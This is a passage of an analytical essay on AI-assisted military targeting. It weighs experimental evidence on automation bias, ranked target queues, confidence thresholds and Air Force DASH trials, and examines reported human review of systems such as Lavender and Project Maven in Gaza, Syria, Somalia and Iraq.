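| Civilian comparison | 702 people | None described | None |
| Decision | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Approve a strike or not | Shoot or hold fire |
| Length | 10 rounds, median 12 minutes with questionnaire | Not given | 12 clips, about 20 minutes with questionnaire |
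| Time limit | 10 or 7 seconds | None described | About 20 seconds |
| Long or ranked queue | No | None described | No |
| Fatigue | No | None described | No |
| Commander's demand for targets | No | None described | No |

Only the West Point experiment put participants under much time pressure, and they faced no consequences for being slow. In Australia, several trainees found the clips too long and felt no urgency. The researchers warn that having plenty of time may have made the labels less important.

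The number of decisions is probably the largest difference. If a cell of twenty people reached the US Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 targets an hour and shared the work equally, each person would make 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift. No West Point or Australian participant made more than twelve. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. An officer who distrusts the machine's first nomination may no longer be checking closely by the three-hundredth.

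Pressure from superiors could also raise approvals without increasing trust in the machine. An officer who must approve a certain number of targets by evening might lower the standard for targets from every source. This makes field reports hard to interpret. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes reportedly hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. The experiments don't show how much each contributed, because none is known to have included the pressure or the fatigue.

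A better experiment could separate automation bias from fatigue and command pressure. Soldiers would review several hundred target nominations over a full shift, half attributed at random to human analysts and half to software. A commander would ask some groups, but not others, for more targets. If approvals of bad nominations rose equally for both sources, fatigue or pressure would be the more likely cause. A rise only in those attributed to software would be much stronger evidence of automation bias.

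Soldiers may also behave differently because researchers are watching. Another reader made this point in a comment on Schneier's post, and it applies to all three studies. Participants who know the study is about AI and killing have a good reason to appear careful, and a larger sample would not fix this.

### Is automation bias assumed more often than shown?

Legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will defer to AI recommendations until their approval is little more than a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky argues that these scholars frequently do so without evidence from targeting and overlook research suggesting that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The claim appears so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom" before anyone has established whether it is true.

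Dobos and colleagues extend the criticism to people who expect military AI to improve decisions. Like pessimists who expect it to make decisions careless, these optimists assume that soldiers will pay attention to what the software tells them. Soldiers in the Australian experiments may not have done so. If that held in the field, the software's labels would have little effect on civilian deaths, whether they were accurate or faulty.

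The criticism is fair for military targeting. Much of the best evidence for automation bias comes from cockpits, and the drone and aircraft experiments used civilians with little or no skill at the task. Using these studies to explain how a trained officer responds to a strike recommendation involves a guess. It may be reasonable, but the West Point result gives some reason to doubt that the rates carry over.

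However, Shereshevsky goes too far in suggesting that the wider research on AI and decisions mainly supports aversion, because researchers have found both aversion to algorithms and a preference for them. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported experiments in which people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Collins's *Algorithm aversion*.

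Both conditions applied to the Australian trainees, who had military training and had formed their own view of the scene. They apply less well to an officer who receives a finished target nomination, has never seen the building and has made no estimate of their own. That officer can only trust the source or ask for more evidence.

Professional scepticism can make judgements less accurate. In the same research, experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) wrote that researchers knew "very little about when and why people exhibit algorithm aversion", and for soldiers that is still largely true. Dobos and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that AI will have no effect in real battles, and Shereshevsky stresses that the Israeli work is a single study with clear limitations.

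## How does a ranked queue shape the decision?

None of the soldiers in those experiments is known to have worked through a queue. In a targeting cell, the software picks the cases and their order, so it can affect which strikes go ahead even if reviewers judge every nomination correctly.

A ranked queue can shape the decision in five ways. Reviewers see some nominations before others, the score may sway them, approving may take less effort than investigating, a long list hurries them, and some candidates never reach them. Hardly anyone has measured these effects with targeting software, so most of the evidence comes from studies of search pages and hospitals.

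### The top of the list

People favour the top of a list even when the order means nothing. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) analysed clicks on reading suggestions that a digital library had shuffled at random, and the higher positions still drew more clicks. But readers also used their own judgement. Wherever the most relevant suggestion appeared, it got an average of 29 percent more clicks than was usual for that position.

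People may favour the top of a ranked list because they have learned that good results are usually there. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022), a study of a website for finding local professionals, suggests that this habit may change once visitors notice that a ranking is poor. An analyst who has seen a model fail in snow might likewise start reading further down the list.

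Unlike a shopper, who can stop at the first good result, a targeting cell may have to go through the whole list. Radiology is a closer match, because trained people have to read every image and a delay can kill someone. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a hospital study in which an AI system moved suspicious brain scans up the worklist. For non-urgent scans it flagged, the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists didn't know the system was involved, so trust in it can't explain the faster reports.

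Changing the order also seems to have more effect than giving advice. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, in which software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for software that only displayed a notification.

Reordering an X-ray queue helps most patients but can harm those whose condition the software misses. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays with data from a Hamburg hospital. The most urgent finding was a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

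| Order of the worklist | Average time to report a pneumothorax | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI order | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI order with a limit on waiting | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Order from a perfect classifier | 30.3 minutes | 320 minutes |

The AI missed 18 percent of the collapsed lungs, and a missed case could sink to the end of the list. When the researchers made the AI more sensitive, so that it missed only 5 percent, the longest time rose to 1,293 minutes. This was probably because the AI also raised many more false alarms, which went ahead of the cases it still missed. A limit on waiting time worked better, because any X-ray that exceeded it moved to the front of the list.

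The simulated radiologist also cleared the whole list once a day, which a targeting cell with 5,000 nominations might never do. A patient usually stays in the hospital, but a howitzer may move within the hour. A low-ranked target can therefore easily go unexamined until it is too late.

A better-ordered queue doesn't always improve the outcome. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays in which hospitals switched AI prioritisation on or off by the day. The median time from X-ray to CT scan was 53 days either way, probably because the delay arose outside the reading queue. Similarly, if approved targets wait hours for a lawyer or an aircraft, the order in which analysts see them may matter little.

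### The score beside the picture

Seeing a number early can pull a person's own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) wants targeting software to hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, calls the effect well documented but doesn't cite a test of it in targeting.

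Some indirect evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists use computer-aided detection software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examined 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones. Readers were more likely to call a woman back for further tests when the mark was larger, even among the normal cases. A larger mark may influence readers as a higher score would, but it may also sit on tissue that would have worried them anyway.

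Two experiments come closer to showing an influence on judgement. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants more often mistook a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had marked the wrong place. They had found the cancer, so the mark apparently affected how they judged it, although the same laboratory did not get this result in every experiment. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched the image before seeing the marks.

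Showing scores also helps, because an analyst who can't see that a detection scored 0.55 may trust it as much as one that scored 0.95. In their synthesis, Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias when a machine gave no confidence level.

A ranked queue adds another risk, because an analyst may count the same evidence twice. The software sorts the queue by score, so an item's place adds no information beyond its score. Suppose an analyst thinks a shape is equally likely to be a howitzer or a trailer, and the software gives it a score that testing has shown should multiply the odds of a howitzer by nine. The odds become 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 percent. If the analyst then treats first place in the queue as further evidence and multiplies by nine again, the odds become 81 to 1, or nearly 99 percent. No experiment cited here has tested whether analysts make this mistake.

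### One click to approve

Talbert argues that reviewers will approve a target by default if questioning it takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Talbert reasons from the design and has no measurements to support the claim, but a study at a Singapore hospital gives some idea of how effort can shape a review.

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first read them in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they read them in an order set by AI, using a tool that turned the AI's findings into a draft report. They could agree or disagree with each suggested finding and type in others.

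The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7 percent of cases but added one that the AI had not flagged in only 3.1 percent. Deleting a finding was easier than adding one in this tool, which may explain some of the gap. The software may also have flagged too much and missed little. Either way, frequent rejections show that reviewers examined the AI's findings, but they are weak evidence of how hard reviewers looked for what it had missed.

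The AI's category also went along with how long the radiologists spent on each image:

| AI category | Median time without AI | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Non-urgent | 2 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Urgent | 2 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Critical | 3 minutes | 1 minute 56 seconds |

Without AI, people reading chest images spent about the same time on most of them. With AI, they spent nearly ten times as long on an image labelled "critical" as on one labelled "normal". Much of the difference may come from typing, since a report on a healthy chest is short. The study did not test accuracy, so we don't know whether the 12 seconds spent on a "normal" image was enough. If it was too short, the patients most at risk were those whose illness the AI had missed.

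Extra effort can also keep people from using the machine. When Kunar's participants had to ask for the software's marks, few did. Operators could likewise leave a second satellite image unopened if it takes several clicks to reach.

These results don't show that approval is always the easiest course in targeting, because the default depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing, as well as on how many clicks each choice takes. A strike may need several signatures, and a nomination that nobody acts on may expire, in which case doing nothing protects whoever is at the aim point. In Patriot's automatic mode, doing nothing let the missile launch.

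### Five thousand nominations in one shift

Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks have 4,800 minutes between them. If the software gives them 200 nominations, they can spend 24 minutes on each, but if it gives them 5,000, they have about 58 seconds for each. Spending 24 minutes on all 5,000 would take 250 reviewers.

The cell could divide its time unequally, spending 30 seconds on every nomination, which takes 2,500 minutes, and using the rest to give 95 of them another 24 minutes each. Somebody would have to choose the 95. The machine's score is the easiest guide to use, but picking the highest scores would give the most time to the cases where the machine's confidence is already highest. The extra time might do more good on borderline scores, or on buildings where a mistake could kill many people.

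The reviewers could also leave most of the list unread, but whether they do depends on their commanders. A book by Yossi Sariel, a former commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, promotes a machine that would resolve the "human bottleneck" in identifying and validating targets, according to GRIP (2025), a Brussels peace-research institute. A commander who sees validation as a bottleneck has a reason to treat careful review as a delay. Talbert warns that no screen design can protect judgement if an organisation rewards speed and punishes hesitation.

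Reviewers may also prefer to act even when waiting would be better. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* calls this tendency action bias, following the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey. The article also cites reports from Gaza of decisions made in as little as 20 seconds.

There is less experimental evidence on pressure than on order. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* cites work by Hanna and colleagues that linked long shifts and large numbers of images to more reading errors. This is a correlation, and the busiest shifts may also bring the hardest cases, but it suggests that trained professionals make more mistakes under a heavy load, whether or not they trust a machine. Radiologists' superiors don't usually ask them to find more cancers by a deadline, so studies of radiologists can't show what happens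 when a commander asks for more targets.

### Below the threshold

A force could also shorten the queue by raising the threshold. Suppose the software scans 10,000 candidates, 500 of which are real targets, and ten reviewers share the resulting list over one shift.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets listed | 300 | 450 |
| False entries listed | 95 | 950 |
| Precision of the list | 76% | 32% |
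| Real targets left off | 200 | 50 |
| Review time per nomination | 12 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The loose threshold adds 150 real targets and 855 false entries, or nearly six false entries for each real one. If reviewers of the strict list wrongly approve one false entry in ten, they make nine or ten mistakes. To make no more mistakes with the loose list, they would have to approve only one false entry in a hundred, with less than a third of the time to review each entry. The strict list is therefore probably safer for people near a false target, even though it misses four times as many real targets.

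The queue doesn't show a reviewer the 200 real targets that the strict threshold misses. About three in four of the nominations it does show are real, so the software looks good. Checking the rejected candidates would be slow because only about 2 percent of them are real, and Kunar notes that people miss a high proportion of targets that appear only rarely.

In breast screening, people miss more cancers when software fails to highlight them than when they use no software, according to research summarised in *The message matters*. Those people could still see the whole image. A reviewer who never receives an image can't find the target in it, so filtering a queue could cause even more misses.

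Filtering can still work well if somebody has measured what it leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which software cleared normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. The workload fell by 62.6 percent and false positives by 25.1 percent, while the share of cancers found was no worse than with radiologists alone, within the margin the study had set.

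This is harder to copy in war because an army may never find out what stood at a place it didn't strike, whereas screening programmes can learn later which women had cancer. Enemies, unlike tumours, also adapt to the software. Talbert points to Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery reportedly drew strikes away from the real guns, and one side lost around half its forces. A filter that worked in last month's test may therefore leave out more real targets once the enemy has learned how it selects them.

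### The triage trap

Talbert argues that leaving options out is a different failure from automation bias and needs a different remedy. In automation bias, as he uses the term, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. In what he calls the triage trap, the software filters out all but one "best" target, which the commander can only approve or refuse. Teaching commanders to be sceptical helps with automation bias, but they can't weigh options they don't know about. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty.

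A list can omit real targets, and reviewers can trust the machine too much, but either failure can occur without the other. In the threshold example, reviewers who never made a mistake and had no undue trust in the machine would approve all 300 real targets on the strict list and reject all 95 false entries, but they would still miss the 200 real targets left off it. Showing them the other candidates would fix that, but it would not help reviewers who approve whatever has a high score.

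The line between them is harder to draw in practice, as Talbert's own example shows. In a training exercise, he played on the enemy side, which used AI to monitor hotel surveillance video for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side door with their head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software moved that camera's feed below stronger matches. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person by their uneven walk. The right option was still available, but the software had made it hard to notice.

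If an analyst misses a second howitzer that is visible in the image on screen because the software hasn't marked it with a yellow box, that is an omission error, which researchers have long counted as automation bias. If the software never sends the image, the analyst has nothing to overlook, and "triage trap" is the better description. Many cases will fall between these two, where the analyst could find the missing option with a few clicks or a few hours' work.

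One cue can also cause people both to miss options and to misjudge them. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection* describes how a mark may draw a reader's search towards one area and away from others, and may then affect how the reader judges whatever they find. Researchers who counted only the final mistakes couldn't tell a missed option from a misjudged one. They would need to track where people looked, or vary whether the alternatives were on the screen while keeping the recommendation the same.

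Talbert has no clear real-world case of the triage trap. He concedes that the Patriot crews could see the evidence against the machine's labels but gave it too little weight. He writes that with Lavender, other options either never reached the reviewers or were available only in name because of the time limits. That could be the triage trap, automation bias or haste. He shows that the trap is possible and that scepticism alone wouldn't prevent it, but not how often it happens.

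Not all of Talbert's remedies fit his diagnosis. He wants officers to give a one-sentence reason for each strike and to judge a target before they see its score. Both steps might improve the choice among the targets shown, but neither can restore a target that the software left out. Talbert says that such steps can't fully prevent the trap without a rule on what the software must show.

Human staffs leave out options too. A planning team with twenty minutes will bring its commander a few plans, and the commander may never hear about the others. To show that software narrows the choice, a study would have to compare its list with the one people would have produced instead.

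### When every target is lawful

A ranked queue could also lead to more destruction even if no one makes a mistake. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that war has been less destructive than the law allows partly because armed forces could not find and attack every lawful target. Software that finds many more targets removes this restraint and pushes practice closer to the legal limit.

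Shereshevsky imagines an AI system that finds 50 targets a day, or 18,250 a year, compared with 100 a year for the human-led process. Suppose that each strike would kill one civilian and that the military gain is large enough to make this lawful. Attacking every target from the human-led process would kill 100 civilians, while attacking only a tenth of the AI system's targets would kill 1,825. No single strike would break the rule against excessive harm, because the force must weigh harm against military gain for each attack separately.

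The queue may add to this by making approved targets that have not been attacked seem like unfinished work, an effect that Shereshevsky's essay does not discuss. This may happen when a force has thousands of approved targets on a screen, whereas a force that finds a few at a time has to decide to look for more.

Whether a longer target list leads to more strikes depends on what limits the number of strikes. If a force has bombs for only 100 strikes, a longer list does not increase that number, and could even protect civilians by letting the force choose the 100 targets with the fewest people nearby. If the force has plenty of bombs but too few targets, a longer list probably means more strikes. Sariel's complaint about a bottleneck suggests that at least one senior Israeli officer saw the supply of targets as the limit.

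Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether forces that feel deep hostility would destroy much less without the software, or would keep attacking as many targets as people could find. As one response, he and Shany explore tightening the law for strikes that rely on such software, either by presuming a strike unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm or by allowing attacks only on high-value targets. Lawyers would then have to define "high-value", and the defending side might have more reason to hide among civilians.

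### The case for ranking

Whatever method it uses, a cell with more candidates than it has time to review will leave some unread. Reading in order of arrival is also a ranking, and often a poor one. In the threshold example, ten reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each of 395 candidates. If they picked those 395 at random from the 10,000, they would expect to find about 20 real targets, compared with 300 from the strict list.

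Software can also give operators more options. The US Air Force has tested this in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these trials, officers and software developers work together on tools to speed up battle management (Edwards, 2025, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*).

In the Air Force's DASH-2 test in the summer of 2025, software and human teams matched weapons to targets. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human teams took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Software therefore does not always narrow a commander's choice, though some of the ten options would not have worked. A Space Force general gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed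 for cloudy weather.

The software could also produce far more options than anyone could use. According to the U.S. Air Force, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and reading all 6,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. The tools therefore ranked their solutions by the commander's intent, according to Col. John Ohlund, who was in charge and spoke to DefenseScoop. The commander will probably see only the first few of 300 options, even though the tool nominally offers a wider choice.

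The most favourable result comes from DASH-3, held that autumn. Six companies and one military team brought tools that wrote whole plans for tasks such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a drifting warship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human ones. The software took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes.

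In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could process them. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out.

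The 97 percent figure is for the best tool only, and the Air Force gave no figure for the others. People also handled weather manually in the trial, announcing events such as a closed airfield, so it was a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the problem with clouds that appeared in DASH-2.

More importantly for a targeting cell, the trial compared plans written by machines with plans written by people. The Air Force reported no figures on how well officers chose among the machine's plans or how often they caught a bad one. If the best tool offered ten plans, each with an independent 3 percent chance of being unsound, about one set in four would contain at least one unsound plan. An officer who always took the first plan would usually get a sound one, but the trial can't show whether officers would notice when it was unsound. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical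 at first but came to trust the software after seeing plans that were "about 80% solutions". That trust may have been justified, but nobody reported testing it.

DASH-3 also didn't test whether the targets were real, so a plan could count as valid even if it sent a bomber to a farm trailer.

In May 2026, the Air Force combined several of these tools in a larger trial called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes how one tool recommended actions against a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and the last built a plan around each pair of action and means, working down the ranking. An option that drops out early can't return. If each of the three tools had a 90 percent chance of keeping the best option, and the chances were independent, that option would reach the commander 73 percent of the time.

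One captain said that with the software, the team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken without it. The team could also have used the time saved to examine one task more closely. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says that analysis of the data was still under way and that the goal was to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later DASH trial, a scientist from the Air Force's research laboratory says that well-designed software can free up an operator's mental resources. The account gives no error rates and doesn't report whether the operators used those resources to look for options missing from the menu.

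## What is known about human checks in Gaza, Somalia, Syria, Iraq and Iran?

The Air Force has described how its trials worked, but no armed force appears to have published how often reviewers in a real war accepted the machine's recommendations or how long they looked at each target. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officers, groups that count civilian deaths, and Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Official statements usually describe the procedure. Admiral Cooper, for example, wrote that humans always make the final decision.

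### Gaza: a list of 37,000 names

Two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the systems that Israel used to find targets in Gaza. According to Common Dreams' summary of their reports, the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, dozens in a single day, and Lavender marks people. According to The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

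Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics associated with militants they had. People with high scores became possible targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. Intelligence officers said Lavender was 90 percent accurate. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but noted that the officers were all unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts.

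The 90 percent figure probably means that 90 percent of the people on Lavender's list were correctly identified as militants, in which case about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not belong on it. It is unlikely to be the share of Gaza's whole population that Lavender classified correctly, because about 2.2 million people lived there and a system that wrongly marked one civilian in ten would have listed more than 200,000 of them. The estimate of 3,700 also depends on who counts as a militant. Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to rate rescuers as likely militants.

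The Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to thoroughly check why the machine had picked a name or to examine the raw intelligence, according to Longreads' (2024) introduction to the +972 investigation. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who did "dozens of them every day" and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

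Even 100 names at 20 seconds each take only 33 minutes, so the length of the queue doesn't seem to explain why the checks were so short. The officer may have had other duties, but according to Fortune's account, most people on the list were of such low importance that officers spent only seconds on them.

Checking a target's sex would probably have caught few of the mistakes. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong and one in ten of those belonged to a woman, reviewers who rejected only the women would remove 370 names and approve 36,630, or 99 percent. About 9 percent of the approved names would still be wrong.

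The Israeli military disputes this picture of human review, although Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that it did not deny that Lavender exists. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. That could be true even if the +972 account is right in every detail, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made a decision. In an April 2024 statement, the military also said that analysts must examine each target independently, which is much harder to reconcile with a 20-second look. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the officer's habits were typical or how many names reviewers rejected.

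If the unnamed officers are right, their accounts of Gaza are better evidence of an army policy than of a weakness in human attention. An officer who calls himself a stamp of approval does not sound as if the software fooled him. He may have thought the list was full of mistakes and approved it anyway, because the army had given its officers permission to do so. As far as published accounts show, the Israeli personnel who were wary of AI recommendations in simulated strikes had no such permission, so that experiment doesn't contradict the reports from Gaza.

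Later reporting suggests that the confidence levels commanders chose mattered more than operators' haste. This is plausible, because lowering the threshold adds the weakest cases to the list before any reviewer sees them. Suppose a strict threshold produces a list of 20,000 names that is 95 percent correct, and a commander lowers it to produce a list of 37,000 names that is 90 percent correct. The number of people wrongly listed rises from 1,000 to 3,700. A reviewer who checks only for women would catch very few of these errors, however careful he is.

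### Operators who unplugged Maven

Some American special operators found Project Maven's early software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare's account of Manson's book. They later used it sometimes, with a contractor's help, after the models proved able to pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong, so a reviewer would have been right to reject most of them.

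Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. This may be consistent with Manson's account that most detections were wrong, because the two could be measuring different things. For example, a model that detects 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 100 rocks as vehicles has found 80 percent of the vehicles, yet 56 percent of its detections are wrong.

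The most quoted comparison, from 2024, put Maven's recognition accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. According to Airwars, Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape. On those figures, analysts who relied on Maven instead of their own judgement would have been less accurate, though it might still have helped them decide where to look.

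The 2024 figures probably understate what the current models can do. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has "improved dramatically" since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but it gives no newer recognition score, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published one. A newer score would be useful only if published with the test conditions and confidence levels. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, mentions a separate Air Force targeting program that was correct about 25 percent of the time at a stated confidence of 90 percent. Operators who trusted the 90 percent figure would have been badly misled, even if they understood what a confidence score is.

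Central Command has also rejected some of its software's recommendations. In 2023 its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that in a conflict officials would usually put immature AI "to the side" or use it only where they were very certain of the risks (Washington Technology, *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says*, 2023). By February 2024, Moore was describing a wider role for computer vision in finding targets. But when the command tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, the results "frequently fell short", according to TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes*. Moore added that a human checks every step that involves AI.

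The failed recommendation engine is better evidence of active checking than Moore's statement about human checks, because somebody must have compared the engine's proposals with what people would have done and found them worse. The command kept the software that found objects but was dissatisfied with the software that suggested how to attack them, which looks like calibrated reliance by an organisation. Neither the engine's failure nor Moore's statement shows how often individual analysts caught bad detections during a night of strikes.

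### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home through the village of Barisha after a day at an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle and killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes this account from an interview Barakat gave to the American broadcaster NPR.

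Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were the civilians Barakat describes, the mistake came afterwards, when someone decided that the vehicle was a threat. The published accounts don't say what the commander saw, how long he had to look, or whether anyone else examined the video. They also don't say whether the software gave him anything beyond the detection, such as a label that could have made the vehicle seem hostile.

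Barisha is therefore a weak example of automation bias, but a good one of how software can influence a decision without recommending anything. Nobody had to decide what to do about the vehicle until the software found it. In the middle of a raid, an object may look suspicious just because it has suddenly appeared on the screen. No public record could settle whether the commander would have reacted the same way if a soldier had spotted the vehicle. The software found both the person in the bushes and the farm workers' vehicle after people had missed them, and in each case it left people to identify what it had found.

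### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, Maven's models arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes, has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published a comparison of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The next table gives the main figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), along with deaths per strike calculated from them.

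| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19.

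The higher toll per strike may be partly due to chance. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time, even with no change in the risk per strike.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI. The change also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules.

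Maven could still have caused some of the additional strikes by finding more targets, and therefore some of the 35 deaths that seem to come from the increase in strikes alone. It may also have prevented deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. The comparison can't separate these possibilities because nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. The total number of American strikes it assisted remains classified. Maven's arrival at a base doesn't prove that anyone there used it, since the special operators in Manson's account unplugged theirs.

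Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, and it matters because advocates of the technology often promise greater precision. A reader could easily take the headline to mean that Maven increased harm, which is a much stronger claim. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

A more convincing study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Even then, commanders might have used the software mainly for the hardest cases, which would make it look more dangerous than it was. And even if Maven did cause a rise in deaths, that would not show that operators trusted it too much, because they could have checked every detection properly and attacked more of the targets it found.

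US Africa Command counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison for newer versions of Maven will therefore have to rely more on local reports.

### Iraq, 2024: "no way of knowing"

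Machine-learning algorithms helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 American strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, Moore, an American official, told Bloomberg News in an interview carried by BNN Bloomberg. The United States was attacking Iranian-backed militias and allied forces after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan.

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died that night in Iraq when a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him, according to his brother. The US military later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes and said it had contacted the family. Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi and obtained a condolence letter to his brother dated January 2025. Unlike most claims about Lavender, these facts rest on documents and a named witness.

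Central Command then gave Airwars two answers that are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

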